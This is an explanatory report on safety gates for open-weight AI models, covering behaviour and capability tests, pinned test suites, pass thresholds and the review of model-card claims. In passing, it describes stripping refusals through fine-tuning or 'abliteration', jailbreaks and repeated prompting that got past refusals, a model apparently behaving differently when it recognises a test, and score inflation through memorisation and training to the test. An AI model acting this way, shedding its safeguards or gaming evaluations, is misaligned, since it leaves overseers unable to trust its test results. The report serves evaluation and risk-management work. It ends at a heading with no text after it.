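# Safety gates for open-weight AI models and the review of model-card safety claims

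## Open weights, safety tests and model cards

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions or even trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to a user. Anyone who has them can run, study and change the model. Z.ai and Moonshot in China publish models this way, as does Amazon with Ergo. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access instead.

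A developer that wants to publish a model must decide whether to release the weights and what to tell the public about their safety. For the first decision, it can use a release gate, a rule that the weights go out only if the model meets stated test conditions. (In August 2026 Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model but held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).) For the second, it needs a claims review, a separate check that the evidence supports each sentence in its public statements. Many of those sentences are in the model card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. A model can be fit to publish even if the evidence doesn't support much of what its developer wants to write about it.

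People often call open-weight models "open source", which tends to overstate how open they are. Developers usually withhold the training data, and often much of the code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights matter most when assessing risk anyway, because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

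### What a publisher of weights gives up

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, where users send requests and get answers back. Because all the traffic passes through these servers, the provider can block certain requests or answers, use logs to detect patterns of abuse, and ban the accounts responsible. If someone finds a way around the filter, the provider can patch it for every user at once. In the worst case, it can switch the model off.

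In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The company had been weighing this risk for some years. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version, and published the full weights only after it had seen no significant misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, a much stronger model, through a hosted interface, partly so that it could adjust access later if harmful uses appeared.

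Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the publisher can no longer control that copy. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after release, the developer permanently loses the means to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access or withdraw the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional, since a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

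A publisher that finds an ordinary flaw in its open-weight model can release a corrected version, but the correction helps only if downstream developers install it, and the publisher cannot see who is still running the old one. Licence terms also do little to control how a model is used. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use although the licence forbade it.

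Hosting a model doesn't guarantee its safety. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics) in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Because xAI and Google host these models, they can repair them, which developers can't do for open-weight copies that others have already downloaded.

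Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up requires 64 or more AI chips, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Hobbyists therefore can't run the largest models at home. But the hardware requirement does little to stop a well-funded group, and a cloud company can rent the model out to people without the hardware. Tse and colleagues also note that one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else. Any test that could change the decision to publish therefore has to happen before the upload.

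### Why developers publish weights

Companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. In its comment, OpenAI listed brand, recruiting and the chance to attract outside developers, who could build on a company's technology and speed up its work. But publishing weights also reduces a company's pricing power somewhat, because nearly any cloud provider can then sell the same model. According to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, in July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for one of its open-weight models, while the cheapest rival host charged $0.18 for the same model.

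Open weights let users keep their data on their own premises, adapt the model to a narrow task and pay only for computing. No provider can change or retire the copy they run. Tse and colleagues sort the wider benefits into four groups: outside scrutiny of the model, research, adoption and innovation, and a broader spread of power over AI. For example, researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, because a hosted interface gives them only the model's answers. A community whose language the big companies neglect can train the model further on its own texts.

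Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, co-wrote that framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, so readers can expect a favorable account of the benefits. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, accepts many of the same points, and some of its own safety research depends on access to weights.

The most disputed benefit of open weights is defence. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster, and one technology company's experience doesn't show whether hospitals can keep up.

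### How capable open-weight models are now

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

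On a different index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In September, the best open model had trailed the leader on that index by only three points. Between the two comparisons, stronger closed models came out and the firm changed the tests that make up the index.

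The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from after January 2025, estimated the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data.

The gap in dangerous skills is more pressing for safety, and it has been measured best for hacking. AISI reported in July 2026 that the leading open models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In October, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found a gap of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix problems before anyone can get similar skills without the safeguards.

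Open-weight models are still quite capable even with a half-year lag. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI's result agrees with theirs on this point.

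### Tests of behaviour and tests of capability

Developers and outside evaluators run two kinds of safety test on open-weight models. In a behaviour test, the evaluator sends the model requests it should decline and counts how often it declines them. In a capability test, the evaluator sets a dangerous task with a checkable result, such as breaking into a simulated network, and records how far the model gets. Refusals spoil a capability test because it is meant to measure what the model could do if it did not refuse.

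The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran both sorts of test on an open-weight model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). To test behaviour, it sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each stating a malicious purpose plainly. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but stated no malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. So even as a measure of behaviour, the refusal score depended heavily on how the request was worded.

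CAISI measured capability with a benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, scoring how much control over the engine each model's exploits achieved. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent of the available points, GPT-5.5 41 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57 percent, a ranking that could not have been inferred from the refusal rates. CAISI ran the closed models with their surrounding guardrails switched off for these tests.

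The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI set, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not finish the hacking benchmark. Claude's refusals are an excellent result for behaviour, but they prevented SaferAI from measuring the model's hacking capability.

For open weights, it matters a great deal whether a model refuses a harmful task or is unable to do it. Suppose model A agrees to all 100 requests for help with a break-in but fails at every one, while model B refuses 99 of them but has the skill to carry out 60. Judged by refusals, B looks far safer. But refusals are a product of training, and once the weights are online, anyone who holds them can often remove the refusals with little compute, either by further training or by "abliteration", which means editing out the part of the model that produces refusals.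 B would still have its skill at break-ins afterwards, and removing refusals would not give A that skill.

Behaviour tests still have some value, because many people will run the model unmodified and a refusal will deter some of them, though perhaps not for long. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

Capability scores can be too low or too high. AISI thinks its figures slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Memorisation can have the opposite effect. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had memorised in training contributed to the answer (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model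 GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). A model that remembers the original code can more easily spot what someone changed, so its score may overstate how well it would do on a program it had never seen.

### Where model cards come from and who reads them

Model cards predate the current worry about hacking. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Makers of electronic components already published datasheets showing how a part performs under different conditions, but users of machine-learning models had nothing comparable and tended to learn about failures from the people harmed by them. One of the paper's examples is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face.

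The proposed card has nine sections. Eight cover the identity of the model and its maker, its intended use, its training data, its test data, the choice of metrics, the results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. The ninth, "factors", covers whatever might change the model's performance, such as the age or skin type of the people in a photograph. The researchers mainly wanted developers to report results separately for such groups instead of giving one average. In the intended-use section, developers also name the uses they did not design for, an idea the researchers took from warning labels on food and toys. The researchers wrote two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

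Neither of those programs could have helped anyone attack a network. In 2019 the concern was mostly that models would work badly for some people, and model cards began to cover the misuse of capable models later. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which grades how open a release is, lists risks and mitigations among the things a card should cover.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for developers choosing a model, companies deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and members of the public affected by a model's decisions. The last group may benefit least. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Those who choose models do seem to give cards some attention, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, reported that cards had a moderate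 effect on downloads.

Model cards matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The provider of a hosted model knows the model's weak points and can build guardrails for them, but someone who downloads open weights has to decide alone which protections to add, and the model card may be their only guide.

The company that made a model normally writes its model card. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, a caveat that *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) extends to all documentation of this kind. Even an honest developer may mislead readers if its tests make the model look better than it is. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.2's capability lay roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that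 CAISI had written itself and kept private. Z.ai's claim was about coding, which any customer can check by giving the model work, but CAISI found no Z.ai results on hacking skill, refusals or resistance to hijacking to compare with its own.

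## What a release gate is and why its tests are fixed in advance

A release gate is a rule for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. It needs more than a threshold such as "The model must break our safety policy in no more than 2 percent of its answers." Two teams could apply that threshold to the same model and reach opposite decisions, because it doesn't specify which saved version of the weights to test, which prompts to send, how to judge the answers or who makes the final decision. A full release gate specifies all of these, and the developer fixes every part, with version numbers, before anyone knows the results.

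The table lists the parts, with entries for an invented company and model.

| Part | What the developer fixes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact saved version of the weights | The file saved on 3 March, with its digital fingerprint |
| Suite version | The test items | Version 2.1: 1,000 hidden prompts and ten hacking tasks |
| Prompts and sampling settings | The text around each item and the randomness of the answers | No extra instructions, reasoning on, temperature 1.0 |
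| Elicitation effort | How hard the testers try to draw out capability | Two engineers for two weeks, ten tries per hacking task |
| Grader | Who or what judges the answers, and which version | An open-weight grading model, version 4 |
| Statistic | The number that the testers calculate | Share of answers that break the policy; hacking tasks completed |
| Threshold | The level that separates a pass from a fail | 2 percent; no tasks |
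| Decision rule | How the results turn into a decision | No upload if either number is above its threshold |
| Signatory | The person who signs the decision | The head of safety |

Some of these parts can change the result even though they seem minor. In its model card for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Users can also switch the model's step-by-step reasoning on or off, so a gate that tests only with reasoning on doesn't cover a normal way of using the model.

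Elicitation effort matters most in capability tests, because a model passes by scoring low, and a tester who makes little effort gets a low score. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, requires state-of-the-art elicitation for this reason. It also requires reproducible tests and a safety margin, which is a gap between the measured result and the unacceptable level.

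### Benchmarks, red teams and company frameworks

A benchmark score is only a measurement. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on browser exploits, and no one had to do anything as a result. The test could have served as a gate if Z.ai had announced beforehand that it would withhold the weights of any model scoring above, say, 15 percent.

In a red-team exercise, specialists attack the model however they like. Google's developer guidance describes red teaming as less structured than other safety tests. This freedom helps red teams find problems that no test suite covers, but two teams testing the same model will find different things, so it's hard to set a pass mark. Google does seem to have one for its hosted models, since the model card for Gemini 4 Argon reports red-team results that "satisfied required launch thresholds". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this phrase with some unease in *Gemini 4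 Argon*.

A company-wide safety framework is a policy for all of a developer's advanced models. It describes which capabilities would be too dangerous and what the company would do about them. METR's template, for instance, rules out open weights for any model that could guide non-experts through making a chemical or biological weapon capable of mass casualties. To enforce that rule, someone still has to choose the tasks, the number of tries and the score that counts as "could". The template's hacking threshold is closer to a release gate, since it sets the danger level at a 50% success rate on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours, but a gate would also name the challenges.

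Most published frameworks are vaguer than that. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The reviewers also found it unclear who made the final decision.

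### The argument for pinning

The case for fixing the tests in advance has three premises:

1. The people who interpret the results usually want to publish the model.
2. A finished test still leaves them many choices about how to turn answers into a score.
3. If they have to make those choices before seeing the results, they can't pick the ones that favour publication.

By the time results arrive, the company has paid for the training run and may have promised customers a release date. Even an honest team will then tend to look for mistakes in the test if the model fails, and to move on if it passes. Few companies have committed in writing to doing much about this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for the involvement of internal audit.

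Leaving a few scoring choices open gives a team many chances to pass. Suppose the invented model breaks the policy on 24 of its 1,000 prompts, or 2.4 percent, which is over the 2 percent limit. The team could drop six of the failed prompts as ambiguous, which gives 18 out of 994, or 1.8 percent. It could also count only severe violations, lower the temperature, or take the majority of three answers to each prompt. All of these changes are defensible. Five such yes-or-no choices give 32 ways to score the same model, and a team that wants to publish needs only one that comes in under 2 percent.

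Real test results leave similar room for choice. Google warns developers that results on the same public benchmark can vary with how it is set up. Mowshowitz accuses Google of switching between older Gemini models when making comparisons with Argon, so that Argon always came out ahead.

Pinning moves these choices to a time when nobody knows which option will help the model pass. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason. A developer can still choose an easy suite at the outset, especially if it knows how earlier checkpoints scored. A pinned plan will convince outsiders only if it carries a date they can check.

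Some developers prefer to keep their flexibility. In its framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Mowshowitz sees a trend everywhere towards holistic assessment, in which a company runs many tests and then makes an overall judgment. He thinks this works if the company has a strong safety culture and otherwise fails completely.

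So the disagreement is largely about how far to trust the people who decide. Open weights strengthen the case for fixing the tests in advance, because wrongly blocking a harmless model delays its release by weeks or months, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after the upload. Fixed tests can still leave some room for judgement. A gate can let an expert stop a model that passes, while requiring a waiver (a recorded decision to release despite an unmet condition) for a model that fails.

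### Stale suites and training to the test

One objection to pinning is that fixed tests go out of date. A suite written in January can't include an attack invented in June. Google notes that very capable models have scored close to 99 percent on some public benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure progress.

A test suite can also miss attacks that are already well known. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers results on AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Several leading models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreak prompts. A gate that tested only ordinary requests could have passed a model that was unsafe when given jailbreak prompts.

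The developer can revise the suite between releases, but not in the middle of one. It should then run both versions on the new model and the new version on the previous model. Suppose the previous model broke the policy on 1 percent of the prompts in version 1, and the new model breaks it on 0.8 percent of version 1 and 3 percent of version 2. Those results alone don't show whether version 2 is harder or the new model is weak in areas that version 1 missed. If the previous model breaks the policy on 4 percent of version 2, harder prompts are the likelier explanation.

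Reusing an old test makes such comparisons possible. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports results on a refusal test that the company introduced with an earlier model, Grok 4.

The other objection is that developers train towards whatever test they have to pass. Training on failures is one way to make a model safer, but a model trained on the test prompts may overfit, learning to refuse those prompts and not others like them. Its score then no longer predicts how it will respond to the public.

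The usual remedy for overfitting to the tests is to hold out some items that the training team never sees. Google recommends this in its guidance and sends only high-level findings back to the people who train the model. This slows overfitting but doesn't stop it. If the testers report after every round that the model is weak on, for example, self-harm questions in Spanish, the team can train towards the held-out set without seeing its prompts. Running many checkpoints through the held-out set and keeping the best one has a similar effect. The developer therefore has to limit how often it uses the held-out items and replace them from time to time.

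Hidden prompts also don't help much if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models were, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results.

### Hard cases

Developers often compress a model so that it fits on smaller machines. Google published compressed versions of Gemma 4 alongside the originals. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), compression reduces the memory needed for the largest model from 64 gigabytes to 19.2, and for the smallest from 4.6 to 0.8. Compression stores the weights with fewer digits, so the compressed file is a different checkpoint, and the original's gate result doesn't automatically apply to it.

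Google used a training method that prepares the model for compression, and it reports minimal impact on quality. But a small change could still affect whether the model refuses a borderline request, and average scores on ordinary tasks might not reveal it. Tests of the original model can't rule this out either. For an earlier model, Gemma 3n, Google ran its published benchmarks at full precision. The safest rule is to run the gate on every file the developer uploads. If that is too expensive, the developer can choose a smaller, fixed set of test items in advance for the compressed files, and run the full suite if the answers differ by more than a stated amount.

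Many test suites use a second AI model to grade the answers, so updating that grader can change the result. Suppose 25 of the tested model's 1,000 answers actually break the policy. The pinned grader flags 18 of them, so the model passes at 1.8 percent. An updated grader flags 23, and the same answers fail at 2.3 percent.

If the company rents its grader from another provider, that switch can happen without warning. An open-weight grader avoids this problem because the tester can keep the same file indefinitely. The developer should also save every answer so that it can grade them all with both versions and ask people to read any they grade differently. The pinned grader still determines the official score, but in this example the readers would find five real violations that it had missed, giving the signatory good reason to stop the release anyway.

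Sometimes a test prompt is faulty. Suppose the model fails on 21 of 1,000 prompts, or 2.1 percent, and the team then discovers that three of the failed prompts were harmless requests mislabelled as dangerous. Removing them lowers the rate to 18 out of 997, or 1.8 percent, and the model passes. The correction is valid, but the team looked for faults only among the failures. If a search of the passes turned up three violations that the grader had missed, the rate would return to 2.1 percent (21 out of 997) and the model would fail again.

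Under a fair rule, reviewers check the whole test suite, or a random sample of it, without knowing how the model did on each item. The developer then removes any faulty items from both the new model's score and the previous model's, and records the results before and after the correction.

Suppose the model fails on 30 prompts, the team trains it on those 30, and it fails on only two when they run the same suite again. The model may have become safer, or it may have memorised the prompts. Testing it on 1,000 new but similar prompts would help to tell which. If it failed on 28, that would suggest it had mostly memorised the old prompts, whereas nine failures would suggest the training had made the model safer on other prompts too.

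Prompts that the training team has seen shouldn't count towards a later pass, though they remain useful for checking that old problems haven't returned. The developer therefore needs to write reserve sets before the first test. Three sealed sets allow three attempts, but each attempt gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. The retrained model is a new checkpoint, so it has to go through the whole gate, including the parts that the old one passed.

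### Google's tests for Gemma

Google's first *Gemini* report (2023) describes "assurance evaluations" that a group outside the model development team ran on strictly held-out data, usually at the end of a key milestone or training run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that these tests informed Google's release decisions.

The 2025 model card for Gemma 3n gives the clearest account for open weights. Google describes the same arrangement, in which separate testers use hidden prompts and give the model team only high-level findings. Notable results go to Google's Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review. The testers ran the model without safety filters, which is the right set-up for open weights. Google reports "minimal policy violations" but admits that the prompts were mainly in English, although the training data covered more than 140 languages.

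These are several parts of a gate, but the card gives no pass threshold, suite version, violation rate or criteria for which results are notable enough for the council to see.

Google disclosed less about the process for Gemma 4. The model card and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* both state that the models went through the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini, again without filters and with minimal violations. Neither document mentions assurance evaluations in its account of the safety tests. Google probably ran them anyway, because it still described them in its developer guidance in April 2026, the month it released Gemma 4's weights according to Vals AI's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026).

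Most of the results Google gives are comparisons. It reports that Gemma 4 improved on earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card likewise gives automated safety scores as changes in performance. A model can improve on its predecessor and still exceed a sensible limit on unsafe output. Google has documented that held-out tests inform its decision to publish Gemma, but not that it uses a fixed rule to decide.

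### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, publishes far more detail about AILuminate. Version 1.0 tests chat models in twelve hazard categories. MLCommons wrote more than 24,000 prompts per language, of which 12,000 are public practice prompts and 12,000 are private ones for the official test. Developers can use the practice prompts to see what the test is like and improve their models, while MLCommons withholds the private ones to prevent overfitting. It grades responses with a group of open safety-evaluation models that it tuned for the job, and acknowledges that automatic grading adds some noise.

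The grades depend mostly on how a model compares with a reference system. The last column shows what the grades would mean if the reference system broke the rules in 2 percent of its answers, a figure invented for illustration.

| Grade | Rule | With a 2 percent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's violations | Above 6 percent |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | Above 3 percent, up to 6 |
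| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1 to 3 percent |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Below 1 percent |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1 percent of answers | Fewer than 12 in 12,000 |

Only the top grade has an absolute cut-off. The others are relative to reference models, which MLCommons drew from the best small open models of the time. If it later chose safer reference models, a model that gave the same answers could drop from Good to Fair. A developer that built a gate on AILuminate would therefore have to fix the reference models along with the prompts and the grader, which in practice means naming the benchmark version.

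AILuminate isn't a gate by itself, because a Poor grade doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model. A developer could turn it into one by committing in advance to upload no model that grades below Good on the official test. The developer would have to test the bare model, without guardrails, which AILuminate allows according to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* entry.

Even then, the gate would have large gaps. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 covers only single exchanges, one prompt and one response, and only harm from the content of the response. It doesn't measure whether a model can break into a network. MLCommons' separate jailbreak benchmark is still a draft, at version 0.5, and its published results don't identify the models.

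### Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral, IBM and Ai2

Among other publishers of open weights, Amazon and Nvidia were on METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, but Mistral, IBM and the research institute Ai2 were not. METR found that Amazon's policy included conditions for halting deployment, while Nvidia's included conditions only for halting development. Amazon also defines critical capability thresholds and promises "appropriate safeguards" for any model that crosses them. These are company-wide commitments, so being on or off the list doesn't show whether a company ran pinned tests on a particular model such as Ergo.

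## Where the pass threshold comes from

A developer can set a pass threshold in three ways. It can use an absolute limit, a fixed number that the model's score must not exceed. It can compare the model with models that are already available. Or it can start from a red line, an outcome or level of capability it treats as unacceptable, and require the model to stay below it by a safety margin.

The choice of threshold can determine whether a company releases the weights. Suppose a company's model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks with its guardrails off, after testers have tried hard to draw out its best performance. The strongest open-weight model completes 32 of the same tasks, and the strongest closed model completes 55. The company's red line is a model that could let an unskilled person shut down a hospital's network, and its experts think a model that can complete about 50 of the tasks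 could do that.

| Threshold | Invented rule | Highest passing score | Result at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Complete no more than 25 tasks | 25 | Fail |
| Comparison | Complete no more tasks than the strongest open-weight model | 32 | Pass |
| Red line with a margin | Stay at least 15 tasks below the level that experts consider unacceptable | 35 | Pass |

These limits also change for different reasons. If a rival publishes weights that complete 45 tasks, the company may, under the comparison, publish a model that scores 45, but the other two limits stay the same. If the experts decide that 40 tasks are enough to shut down a hospital, the red-line limit drops to 25 and the model fails. The absolute limit changes only when the company rewrites it.

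Subtracting the margin from a red line gives a single number, much like an absolute limit, but the company has more to defend. It may have picked the absolute limit of 25 because it sounded low. With the red line, it has to explain why 50 tasks would endanger a hospital and why a margin of 15 is enough, and an outsider can dispute either claim.

### xAI's numerical limits

Few companies have published absolute limits, but xAI (2025) included two in the Risk Management Framework it updated that August. The first required its systems to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. xAI had written the benchmark, which also included harmless questions, with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The second required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it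 answers under pressure to lie.

xAI didn't explain how it had arrived at either figure. The honesty limit is generous, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would meet it. The limit on restricted questions sounds much stricter, but people can ask more than one question. At an answer rate of 5 percent, someone who asked 20 restricted questions would get one answer on average. If the questions were independent of each other, the chance of getting at least one answer would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. (The real chance is probably lower, because a model that refuses one question on a topic will tend to refuse the next.)

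An average can also hide a weakness in one area. xAI listed five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, and wanted its models to withhold help with each. If the benchmark contained 200 questions on each step, a model could refuse every question on four steps, answer 49 (almost a quarter) on the fifth, and still pass with 49 out of 1,000 overall.

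These limits would do little to make open-weight models safer. xAI wrote them as criteria for "system deployment", and its deployed systems include filters that check conversations for the restricted topics. Open weights come without those filters, and users can often easily remove the model's refusals.

The framework also named four benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill, which would tell a publisher of weights far more:

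- the Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory skills
- WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking
- BioLP-bench, in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol
- Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges

xAI set no limit on any of these, though it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. For hacking it relied on its models' refusals, on the grounds that outside assessments had found the models less able than a human professional. That is a comparison too, with people instead of other models.

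Even the two numbers weren't quite binding, because xAI allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk a benchmark had identified. For example, it might give a model with risky hacking skills to trusted parties if that would help defenders more than attackers.

xAI had dropped both numbers by the following summer. Its new framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, contains no numerical limits and names no benchmarks (xAI, 2026). xAI now reviews tiers of risk, adds a safety margin and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new framework uses terms and risk categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may partly explain the rewrite.

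The new framework is firmer in one respect, because it requires evaluation before public release and commits xAI to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But it's harder to hold the company to. If an outsider had learned in 2025 that Grok answered 8 percent of the restricted questions, they could have pointed out that it missed xAI's own limit, whereas the same result today wouldn't show that xAI had broken any commitment.

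### Red lines and the three zones

Some red lines include numbers. In its 2025 framework, xAI paid particular attention to requests that carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That describes an unacceptable outcome fairly precisely, but model tests don't measure deaths or dollars, so someone still has to judge what score would indicate that such an outcome is likely.

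Tse and colleagues took their red lines from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The red lines cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Yellow lines accompany them as early warnings that a developer should step up its safety measures. After analysing the risk, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Finding | What happens to the weights |
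|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have altered | The developer publishes them, with documentation, and monitors the effects through whatever feedback it can get |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | The developer restricts access or widens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | The developer suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again |

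The condition for green covers versions of the model that someone has deliberately trained for harm, so a model that is safe only because it refuses requests doesn't qualify.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights because the usual ways of handling medium risk, such as verifying users and filtering their requests, all need a hosted service. Tse and colleagues therefore think the useful question is often which release channel to use. A developer might give vetted researchers access, approve individual downloads, or offer a hosted service while it decides whether to release the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If the developer discovers after publishing the weights that the model belongs in the red zone, it can't withdraw them, and everyone else who hosts, uses or defends against the model has to respond.

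### Why open weights need lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because people will run it in settings the developer can't see or control. The developer also can't choose who uses it, and users will range from people who only know how to paste in a published jailbreak to teams that match the developer in expertise and computing power.

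A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack, and the company will tolerate one success a year on average. If the model is hosted and the guardrails stop 90 of them, each of the other ten can have up to a 10 percent chance of success. If the weights are public, all 100 can try, so each can have a chance of only 1 percent. In general, the highest tolerable chance of success per person is

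T ÷ (N × (1 − b)),

where T is the number of successes the company will tolerate, N is the number of people who try and b is the share that guardrails stop. For open weights, b is zero.

The gap between the two thresholds therefore depends on how good the hosted guardrails are. If they stop only half of the attackers, the hosted limit falls to 2 percent, twice the limit for open weights. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast is less clear in practice, since customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards through the provider's own fine-tuning service. Far.ai's jailbreaks of two hosted models also suggest that b can be low. Either weakness would be a reason to lower the threshold for hosted models, but not to raise the one for open weights.

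Open weights also need a larger safety margin. Developers can judge a hosted model roughly as the provider runs it, but Tse and colleagues want them to judge an open-weight model by the highest performance a well-resourced team could get from it. In the hospital example, if further training could raise a model's score by eight tasks and better software tools could add another five, a model at the highest passing score of 35 would reach 48, just under the red line of 50. A margin of ten would be too small, because a model could pass at 40 and reach 53.

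The final dimension in the framework is society's resilience, meaning how well it can withstand and recover from attacks. Tse and colleagues set this against the model's capability, the settings in which people will use it and the people likely to misuse it. The same weights could therefore be above the threshold this year and below it in two years if hospitals improve their security. But the framework has no scale for any of these quantities, and Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement over a separate test for each, so two careful teams could easily put the same model in different zones.

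Z.ai helped write this argument for stricter treatment of the kind of model it publishes, which makes the argument a little more credible. But the argument gives no numbers, so agreeing to it in principle commits the company to very little.

### The case for marginal risk

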